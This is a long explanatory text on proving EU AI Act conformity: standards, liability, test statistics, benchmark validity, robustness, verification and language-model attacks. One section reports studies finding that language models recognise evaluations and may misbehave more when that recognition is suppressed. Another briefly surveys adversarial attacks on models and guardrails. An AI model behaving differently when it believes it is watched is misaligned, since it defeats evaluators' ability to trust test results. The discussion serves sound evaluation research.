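One draft standard, prEN 18229-2, used to cover both accuracy and robustness. By February 2026, the working group had dealt with the comments on it and was about to send it to the Commission. By July, prEN 18229-2 had become a draft on transparency, and neither accuracy nor robustness appeared in Luxembourg's list of major drafts. In August, the German standards body DIN opened separate projects for the two subjects, listed in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for accuracy and in a parallel entry for robustness. Older references to prEN 18229-2 as the accuracy and robustness standard are therefore out of date.

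The reason for the split is not public, but the Commission's demands may have contributed. When it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their structure, scope and level of technical detail. Its checklist includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Both are hard to achieve in a general accuracy standard, which has to cover very different systems.

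EN 18286 took about eight and a half months to go from the end of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, a draft whose enquiry ends after mid-March 2027 would not be cited by 2 December 2027, when the duties start for lending and the courts. The accuracy and robustness standards could easily miss that date, although a draft that passes its first vote may move faster.

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss its deadline or deliver something inadequate, and no suitable standard is expected soon. Like standards, common specifications give a presumption of conformity, but they bind providers more tightly, because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

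In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps fill gaps with guidance, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Providers could work from guidance, but following it would not give them a presumption of conformity. A company with a credit-scoring system may therefore have to defend its own reading of "appropriate" accuracy, at least at first.

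### The dispute over who writes the standards

Choosing a metric or an acceptable level of risk is partly a political decision, and the people who make it in JTC 21 work largely out of public view. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that the technology industry dominates the process and is in effect writing the rules for its own products. In July 2025, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

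The complaint relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The Commission had nevertheless told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they worked. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry in September 2025 with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In it, she found the Commission's position difficult to reconcile with the recent case law and pointed out that following a standard can in practice be the only way for a company to show that it complies.

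The Commission then acknowledged a central role in requesting, monitoring and reviewing standards, but said the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but do not vote or draft. It refused to treat drafts and minutes as EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and said disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also refused to apply its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, since they would exclude AI developers whose expertise the committee needs.

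In an annex to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC confirmed that their working documents should stay within the bodies cooperating in the work. They pointed to the public enquiry, which is open to all interested parties, and to a website and newsletter that go beyond their usual practice.

In response to the complaint that industry dominates the committee, the Commission cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. But only 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered, and the ETUC newsletter warns that the results may not be representative. A headcount also does not show who drafts the text or who can afford to attend every meeting, and the "independents" may include consultants with industry clients. The complainants' account is incomplete too, because an organisation for small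 businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's decision summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of non-binding suggestions.

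This is a reasonable outcome on the Commission's conduct, but it leaves the campaigners' main worry largely unresolved. Outsiders can comment on a draft at the enquiry stage and read the final standard, but they cannot see which companies argued for a weaker test while the standard was being developed.

### Self-assessment or an outside body?

The case for self-assessment is mostly practical. The provider knows its system best and can repeat the assessment quickly when the system changes. The preamble to the original Act adds that professional certifiers had their experience in product safety, and that AI outside products poses different risks. An engineer who certifies infusion pumps, for example, may not know what makes a credit model unfair. The preamble therefore limits assessment by outside certifiers "at least in an initial phase".

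A provider under internal control chooses the metric, sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, and it loses money if the system fails. The threat of later inspection is supposed to keep the provider honest, but it works better for harms people notice. A patient eventually finds out if a scan-reading system missed a tumour, whereas a rejected borrower rarely learns that the model was wrong. On this argument, lending needs an outside check more than medicine does, yet the Act requires one only in medicine.

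Outside assessment has failed too. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland was responsible for auditing its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected the company's business records. In *Schmitt* (2017), the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the device law of the time to make surprise visits or examine the products, although they had to act on signs of non-compliance. The current device rules require an unannounced audit at least once every five years. Notified bodies still depend on fees from the companies they assess, which may make them reluctant to refuse a certificate.

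There may also be too few notified bodies. In 2023, the EU postponed its deadlines for recertifying older medical devices to 2027 and 2028, partly because notified bodies could not process the applications in time. AI adds work that requires scarce specialists. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which led to the 2026 amendment, lists delays in designating assessment bodies among the reasons for changing the Act.

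The amendment is meant to speed this up. A body can apply once for designation under both product law and the AI Act, where the product law provides for this. Bodies already designated under product law may also assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This temporary permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for medical devices begin. Bodies that rely on it will need a full designation before it expires, or manufacturers could face a queue when the requirements take effect.

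Authorities could improve the evidence by inspecting a random sample of self-assessed systems each year and rerunning some of their tests. Article 74 already gives them access to the documentation and data they would need. This is more realistic than requiring notified bodies to assess every credit-scoring system in 2027, which would probably have caused delays rather than produced better evidence.

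### What conformity is worth in court

Someone injured by an AI system can sue under the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not negligent. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

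Conformity does not protect the manufacturer from such a claim. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court takes safety requirements into account, but it can still find a defect in a product with a valid certificate. The manufacturer has a defence if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. This defence will rarely help under the AI Act, because the Act prescribes hardly any design features and leaves standards voluntary.

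Failure to conform carries more weight. Under Article 10, a court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence it was required to disclose. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

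Suppose the triage tool fails to flag a patient, who then suffers lasting injury in the waiting room. If the patient sues and the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The patient's lawyers might then see the results of both the failed first test and the test without oxygen readings, along with the company's reasons for accepting 12 missed patients in 400. These records could help the company by showing that the tool did better than nurses alone. They could also show that the company knew about a weakness and left it in place. Having no test records would be worse, because their absence could itself prove a breach of the Act.

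These presumptions apply only if the requirements were mandatory at the time. If the tool is a medical device sold in 2027, the patient can rely on breaches of device law but probably not on Articles 9 or 15 of the AI Act, which do not yet apply to such products.

The directive is of little use to borrowers and litigants. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A person who is wrongly refused a loan or wrongly loses a lawsuit because of an AI system would have to rely on other law, such as data protection, anti-discrimination or national liability rules. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some of those claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

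## How much can a test result show about errors in use?

In the triage example, the improved tool missed 12 of 400 critically ill patients, or 3%. The same software could easily have missed 7 or 18 of another 400 such patients from the same hospital. The hospital wants to know the underlying error rate, which is the share of such patients the tool would miss over a very long run, but a test can only narrow down what that rate might be.

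Statisticians allow for luck with a confidence bound. The upper 95% bound is the error rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For 12 misses in 400 patients, the bound is about 4.8%. The company's threshold allowed 5%, so the tool passes even with a margin for luck. Among patients over 75, it missed 8 of 160, or 5%, which is within the 7% allowed for that group. But the bound is almost 9%, so the sample is too small to show that the tool's underlying error rate meets the threshold.

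Article 9(8) of the AI Act does not specify whether the raw result or the bound has to meet the threshold. The bound is the more sensible choice, because if the raw result counted, a provider with a poor system would have the best chance of passing by testing it on few people. A tool that misses 8% of critically ill patients, as the nurses do without it, would flag at least 95% of them in about half of tests on 20 such patients.

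### How many cases a rare error takes

Suppose a system makes a serious error with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent, so that one error makes another no more likely. The chance that *n* cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, the provider needs enough error-free cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

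The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Showing that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 cases with no serious errors. A provider with 100 error-free cases can rule out only rates above about 3%.

If the test finds errors, the provider needs more cases. The calculation is the same, except that it uses the chance of finding at most that many errors instead of the chance of finding none.

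| Serious errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

Five errors in 10,500 cases is an observed rate of about 1 in 2,100, less than half the rate the provider can claim to have ruled out.

These numbers apply separately to each group the provider makes a claim about. If a group makes up 2% of cases, a random sample needs about 150,000 cases to include 3,000 from that group. In the triage example, critically ill patients are 5% of arrivals, so showing that the tool misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them would take records of about 60,000 visits, with no critically ill patient missed. The provider can avoid much of this work by deliberately collecting 3,000 cases from the group and reporting them separately. This requires that enough such cases exist and that the provider can tell who belongs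 to the group, which is difficult for characteristics, such as ethnicity, that few hospitals or banks record.

### Why one hospital counts for so little

The rule of three requires independent cases, and patients at one hospital are not independent because they share equipment, staff and record-keeping habits. Loan applicants at one branch likewise share a local economy. If the tool gives a wrong result for one patient because the hospital records blood pressure in an unusual way, it will probably give a wrong result for the next patient too.

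The design effect measures how much this matters. If every site supplies *m* cases, and the correlation between errors in two cases from the same site is *r*, the variance of the measured error rate is larger than it would be for independent cases by the factor

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

The 1 stands for the case itself and (*m* − 1)*r* for what it shares with the other cases at its site. Dividing the number of cases by this factor gives the effective sample size. With 50 cases per site and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. A test on 3,000 patients from 60 hospitals then gives about as much information as a test on 1,500 independent patients. To match a test on 3,000 independent patients, the provider would need roughly 120 hospitals with 50 patients each.

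Each additional patient from the same hospital adds less information. As *m* grows, the effective sample from one site approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.02 a single hospital never counts for more than 50 independent patients, however many records it supplies. The triage company's 400 critically ill patients all came from one hospital. As evidence about hospitals in general, they are equivalent to about 45 independent patients, too few to rule out that the tool misses 8% of critically ill patients elsewhere, the same share as the nurses miss. They are still good evidence about the hospital they came from. The company also cannot calculate *r* from that hospital alone, because measuring how much sites differ requires data from several sites.

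Rerunning a system on the same cases can show how much its answers vary, but it does not enlarge the sample, so ten runs on one patient still count as one patient.

### Choosing the winner on the test set

Developers usually build several versions of a system and keep the one with the best test score. Suppose a provider tests 20 versions on 400 cases each, and all have a true accuracy of 90%. By chance alone, the scores will have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the square root of 0.9 × 0.1/400. The best of the 20 will score almost 93% on average, although it is no better than the others. This overestimate is smaller if the versions make mostly the same mistakes, but it rarely disappears. Trying many alarm thresholds on the test set and reporting only the best result also overstates performance.

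The standard remedy is to choose versions and thresholds on one set of data, then test the final system once on a separate set that was not used for any choice. A provider also has to fix the sample size beforehand, because adding cases until the result looks good also selects a favourable result.

Using new data for each test does not fully prevent a system from passing by chance after repeated attempts. A system whose error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test at 95% confidence. Over ten tests, each with new patients, its chance of passing at least once is about 40%. An assessor who sees only the successful test cannot correct for this, which is a practical reason to require providers to file failed tests too.

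### Wrong answers and wrong questions

This arithmetic assumes that the test set's recorded answers are correct. If doctors mislabelled 1% of 3,000 scans, a perfect system would appear to make 30 errors, and no test on those labels could demonstrate an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Providers often ask experts to recheck the cases where the system and the label disagree. This removes false errors but leaves cases where the system repeated the doctor's mistake, so the corrected score is too high. Providers could estimate how many such cases remain by also rechecking a random sample of the cases where the system and the label agree.

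With language models, the right question is often unclear. Researchers usually assess them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and use the scores to make claims about abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports such a claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 expert reviewers. Almost every article had a weakness at some step from defining the quality to making the final claim. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most of this literature would not meet the elementary standard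 described above.

The review has limits. Two reviewers judging the same article agreed only moderately, with an average score of 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review also covers academic benchmarks published up to 2024, not the tests that providers run on their own products. But if a provider uses a well-known benchmark for its conformity evidence, that evidence will have the same weaknesses. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how a model handles larger numbers.

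*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two classic checks from psychology for whether a benchmark measures the right thing. Different tests of the same ability should produce similar rankings (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of something else (discriminant validity). Suppose a provider has two tests of whether a system's summaries of court files keep the decisive facts. If both correlate more strongly with a test of fluent writing than with each other, they probably measure how well the summaries are written. Even if the tests passed both checks, the provider would still need a sample of real files to find out how often the system omits a decisive fact in use.

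### Models that have seen the test, or recognise it

Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet, that may include published test questions and answers. A model can then score well by recalling answers, which makes the score weak evidence of how it will handle new cases. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks reused material from earlier ones, which makes it more likely that test questions appear in the training data. A provider that builds on another company's model often cannot inspect that data, so its safest option is to write new test cases, or collect recent ones, and keep them private.

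A model may recognise a test even if the test is new and private. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group. This matters if models behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic found signs that they might. In its 2025 safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations run by an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. More capable models have since replaced those in both studies, and the newer ones are probably no worse at recognising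 tests.

This problem mainly affects systems built on large language models. Software that only classifies scans cannot distinguish a test from ordinary work in a comparable way. Testing a language model on more cases does not help, because every case may contain the same clue that it is a test. A provider can reduce the risk by running real cases, in their usual format, through the software that the hospital, bank or court uses.

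### COMPL-AI, an attempt to turn the Act into benchmarks

The best-known early attempt to measure language models against the Act is *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. The researchers started from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, collected the legal duties related to each, translated them into technical requirements and looked for existing benchmarks to match. One robustness benchmark, for example, makes small changes to yes-or-no questions to see whether the model's answers change when they should.

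They ran the collection on 12 prominent models. Smaller models generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all the models had trouble with fairness and non-discrimination. The benchmarks for general abilities were thorough, but others, such as those for privacy, were often too simple and brittle to support a conclusion. The researchers found no suitable technical tools for interpreting the explainability requirement unambiguously.

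*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that none of the 12 models tested with COMPL-AI fully complied with the Act, which overstates the evidence. The Act sets no pass mark for these benchmarks, and its high-risk requirements apply to a system with an intended purpose, whereas COMPL-AI tested models without one. COMPL-AI also combined duties for high-risk systems with duties for general-purpose models, although it labelled each. Guldimann and colleagues themselves warn that the results have no legal force. COMPL-AI is more useful for deciding what to test than for judging whether a product complies.

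The researchers hoped to contribute to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission now presents that code as a practical compliance tool for model makers. However, following it gives no presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models. The accuracy and robustness standards for high-risk systems are also unfinished, so providers still have no official set of benchmarks to run.

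### Testing under supervision

Tests on old records cannot show how well a system works when staff are hurried and forms are half-completed. The Act provides two ways to find this out before release, under an authority's supervision.

One is the AI regulatory sandbox, in which a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a national authority. The authority advises on the requirements and can stop the test if a serious risk cannot be reduced. At the end, it writes an exit report on the activities and results. Under the amended law, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take this report "positively into account". The report gives no presumption of conformity, however, and if the test covered 200 patients, it provides data on only those 200. The public can read it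 only if both the provider and the authority agree.

A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act but remains liable for any damage. The protection from fines has limited value because most high-risk duties begin only when a system goes on the market.

Sandboxes could be more valuable as a source of test data. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes if the system serves a substantial public interest in a listed area, anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, and several safeguards are in place. The list includes the detection and treatment of disease, so a developer might obtain records from many hospitals. It does not mention lending, so a bank's ordinary credit model would probably not qualify.

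Few sandboxes exist so far. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had one in operation. Spain's sandbox opened that year with 12 high-risk systems. Member states originally had until August 2026 to set one up, and the 2026 amendment gave them another year. Marcelin also warns that authorities may have unequal resources and that providers might seek out the least demanding sandbox. On 4 December 2026, member states agreed on a recommendation setting out common principles for sandboxes in all fields (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026).

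The other way is real-world testing outside a sandbox, under Article 60. Since the 2026 amendment, it has been open to medical devices as well as to the uses in Annex III, although the testing rules in device law still apply. Here the authority polices the test more than it advises on it, and can inspect without warning. The provider must report serious incidents and the final outcome, and if a serious incident occurs, it must reduce the risk immediately or suspend the test.

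Such a test can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a test set, but its time limit makes it weak evidence about rare errors. An emergency department with 50,000 arrivals a year would see about 1,250 critically ill patients in six months, or about 2,500 with the longest possible extension. That is fewer than the 3,000 error-free cases needed to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, and all the patients would come from one hospital. A provider could recruit more hospitals, at greater cost.

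The informed consent requirement may also distort the sample, because its only exception is for law enforcement. A patient who arrives unconscious cannot consent, and there may be no time to find a legal representative. The test could therefore leave out many of the patients for whom a mistake would be most dangerous. Participants may also withdraw at any time and have their data deleted, which can bias the results if those who leave differ from those who stay. A provider should at least report how many people refused, withdrew or could not be asked, and compare their age and condition with the participants' as far as data protection law allows.

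## How can a developer show that a system is robust?

Triage software can fail because a hospital's patients change, a sensor breaks, someone tampers with a record, or someone tampered with the training data years earlier. Article 15 of the AI Act covers all of these causes in some way, but they need different tests, and passing one is hardly evidence that the system would pass the others.

| Threat | Example | Suitable test | What a pass shows |
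|---|---|---|---|
| Natural variation and distribution shift | The hospital buys a new scanner | Data from other sites, devices, periods and groups | Performance is acceptable under those particular conditions |
| Technical faults | A sensor stops sending readings | Deliberately introduced faults | The system copes with the faults the provider thought of |
| Deliberately altered inputs | Someone edits an image so that the system misreads it | Simulated attacks, or a mathematical guarantee | Those attacks failed or, with a guarantee, no change within a stated limit can succeed |
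| Corrupted training data | An insider adds false records | Checks on where the data came from and who could change them | There is no known sign of tampering |

### Stress tests

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of stress test. The first compares performance across groups, such as men and women, within the ordinary test set. The second runs the system on data that differ in a known way, such as images from a different camera. The third changes one feature of a single case and checks whether the output changes when it should not, for example whether a credit score changes when only the applicant's first name is different. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, still uses these three categories.

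Developers can produce altered data themselves by blurring scans or deleting readings. This takes little effort, and they know the correct answers, but it covers only the changes they thought of. External data, from hospitals or banks that had no part in the development, also contain changes that nobody anticipated. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a network for reading road signs that was 96.5% accurate on German signs, 88.2% on Belgian ones and 81.5% on Chinese ones. Its developers had already removed the types of sign that do not exist in the German data, so the errors were all on types that do.

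### Equal on the ordinary test, different under stress

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the ordinary test. Training usually starts from random numbers, so running the same procedure twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. Developers tend to treat models that score equally well as interchangeable.

D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested whether models that do equally well on an ordinary test are equally robust. They trained the same model many times, changing only minor details, often just the random starting numbers. They confirmed that the copies did equally well on the ordinary test, then put them through stress tests. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated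 versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the altered ones.

The same happened with medical software. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in retinal photographs. On a type of camera missing from the training data, the copies' AUCs varied more than on the ordinary test. There were only 287 images from the new camera, but chance would rarely produce such a large difference in spread (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also gave similarly reliable probabilities on the familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on the new one. The evidence from a model for skin conditions was weaker. Its copies differed in how well they performed on particular skin types, but chance could explain most of this,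 and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

A provider that retrains its system therefore has to stress-test the version it sells and cannot reuse the old results, even if the procedure, the data and the score on ordinary cases have not changed. These experiments also suggest that a more robust model need not be less accurate on ordinary cases. A provider could train several versions and keep the one that does best under stress, as long as it then tests that version on fresh data.

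These models are now old, but the problem persists. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected figures from medical imaging studies that had trained the same model repeatedly, and found standard deviations between runs of 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. They then simulated comparisons between two models with a standard deviation of 1 point. With fewer than 300 test cases, even when one model led by 6 points in accuracy, there was still a more than 5% chance that it was no better. Leads of about 1 point were unreliable at any test set size. The underlying studies used only a few hundred cases each, so the simulation may exaggerate the problem for models built on more data.

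### Faults in the equipment and the data supply

Providers usually test how a system handles technical faults by causing them on purpose. They delete readings, switch units, duplicate records or cut the network connection, and check that the system either still works or visibly stops. Stopping is often safer than producing a plausible number from a broken sensor. Providers cannot test every combination of faults, since 20 possible faults already make 190 pairs.

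After release, a fault in the data supply can look just like a change in the patients. If the average temperature that the triage tool receives rises by half a degree, the cause could be a wave of influenza, in which case the readings are correct, or a batch of faulty thermometers. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell how much each kind of change matters. The method reproduces the observed changes in older data with known answers, treating changes in the population separately from faults in the data supply, to estimate how well the model is working now and how much a repair would help. In experiments on real data, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. However, the faults in those experiments were simulated, and real ones may be messier.

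### Attacks, and a guarantee against small ones

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a system gets it wrong. A developer can test a system by simulating such attacks, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack did not work. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound.

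Randomised smoothing avoids this problem for small changes. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and runs the model on all of them. The most common answer becomes the system's answer. If the model gives the same answer for nearly all the noisy copies, a small change to the original image cannot change which answer is most common.

Cohen and colleagues proved how large a change the majority can withstand. The certified radius is

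R = (*s*/2)(*z*(pA) − *z*(pB))

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer and pB is the probability of the second most common. The function *z* converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so *z*(0.9) is about 1.28 and *z*(0.1) is about −1.28. With *s* = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

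The proof uses the worst model that would still give these probabilities. With two possible answers, that model separates them with a straight line at right angles to the direction of the attack. A change of size *d* then lowers *z*(pA) by *d*/*s*. If *d* is 0.4, *z* falls from 1.28 to 0.48, so at least 68% of the noisy copies still get the original answer. At 0.64, *z* reaches zero and the share falls to one half, so the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

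The developer has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the lower 95% bound on pA is about 0.88, which reduces the radius to roughly 0.6. The guarantee then holds with 95% confidence, and the developer can increase that confidence by running more copies.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the model has to classify noisy images. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the version tuned for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of images correctly, and its classification was both correct and certified at that radius for 49%. For the version tuned for a radius of 3, these figures fell to 44% and 12%. The standard classifier that D'Amour and colleagues trained on the same collection reached 76% without smoothing.

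### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving that a network behaves as required for every input in a defined range. In a toy example, a bank approves a loan if 2*a* − *b* is above 1, where *a* is income and *b* is debt. If *a* is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *b* is between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2*a* − *b* is at least 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. The bank therefore approves every applicant in this range, and nobody has to test them one by one.

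Software for large networks repeats such calculations layer by layer, but the ranges tend to become too wide. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, a simple range calculation for *x* − *x* gives a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Splitting the range of *x* in half narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5, and further splits narrow it more. The best current programs combine refined versions of range calculation and splitting. They produce a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time without reaching either.

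Ladner and colleagues compared 13 such programs in July 2026. The largest network had 138 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for it, although some concerned changes to a single pixel. Small networks can also be hard to verify. On two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models and had fewer than 80,000 parameters, the winner proved only 123 of 200 properties, in a test that excluded the easiest cases. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and this test contained almost no false properties that would have exposed a mistake.

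Verification software can have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed program gave 94 such answers. An assessor who receives a formal proof should therefore ask which program produced it and whether another program confirms it. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that others can check.

Certification is mostly out of reach for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, to test whether tiny changes to its internal representation of the input could change the next word. For changes of one size, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. The result is weaker than a strict proof because it relies on a safety factor, which the researchers set high enough to eliminate false certificates in the cases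 they checked.

### Small changes and real ones

A guarantee against small numerical changes does not cover a switch to a new scanner. The radius of 0.64 limits the total change to an image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values, where each value runs from 0 to 1. The guarantee therefore covers changing one value by 163 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by 5 levels each. But a new scanner changes the whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and if all of them change equally, the guarantee covers a change of less than half a brightness level in each. One test in the 2026 competition covered camera movements, but only over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

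Another limit is that a guarantee of stable scores helps only if the scores are right, and a recession can make them wrong. An applicant may have the same income and debts as last year but be more likely to default because local employers are cutting jobs. The model receives the same numbers and gives the same score, which now understates the risk.

Researchers have tried to verify robustness to more realistic changes. One test in the competition combined a classifier of handwritten digits with a second network that generates slanted versions of them, and six programs settled all 72 cases. The resulting guarantee depends on how accurately the second network represents slanted handwriting. Nobody has a comparable model of all the ways scanners or economies can change.

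Formal verification is probably more useful for proving simple rules about small models. The competition included networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out, with rules about how the prediction must change when an input rises. Seven programs settled all 62 cases. A lender could use the same method to try to prove that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers an applicant's score.

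### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from ISO/IEC (2021), surveys the existing methods and describes a typical workflow. In Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) explain how to choose and apply formal methods, as a complement to statistical testing. It covers four properties:

- stability, whether the output stays the same across a range of inputs
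- sensitivity, how much the output varies when the inputs do
- relevance, how much each input contributes to the output
- reachability, whether a system that acts step by step can end up in a dangerous state

Part 3 will cover statistical methods, such as measuring how performance changes on a sample of altered inputs. ISO/IEC closed the vote on the draft on 28 April 2026.

The ISO/IEC series could help a provider justify its choice of method, but the provider still has to decide how large a change its system must withstand. The series applies only to neural networks, whereas many credit models use decision trees or regression. A provider that follows it is not presumed to conform with the AI Act, because the European standard on robustness is unfinished and the Commission has not cited any part of the series in its place.

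### Attacks on language models

In adversarial testing of a language model, people or other programs try to make it break its rules or give false answers. If any attempt succeeds, the model has a weakness. Even after thousands of failed attempts, a developer cannot use the rule of three to show that attacks succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. The rule assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, but a future attacker may use a method that the testers had never heard of.

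This is likely, given how fast the field moves. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers on attacks from 2023 to 2025 and more than 200 on defences, and finds that new attacks appear more often than updates to defences. Most of the defences have no provable guarantee. Text is also harder to reason about than images, because a pixel can become very slightly darker but there is no equally small change to a word, and adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

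*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) adds that the approximations used for larger networks become too loose to be informative when the network processes language. The paper instead proves properties of the last stage of guardrail classifiers, which are separate models that screen for harmful content. These proofs do not cover the language model itself. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to put an upper limit on the probability of rare unsafe outputs. Such a limit is better suited to ordinary use than to attacks, since an attacker looks for the rare cases.

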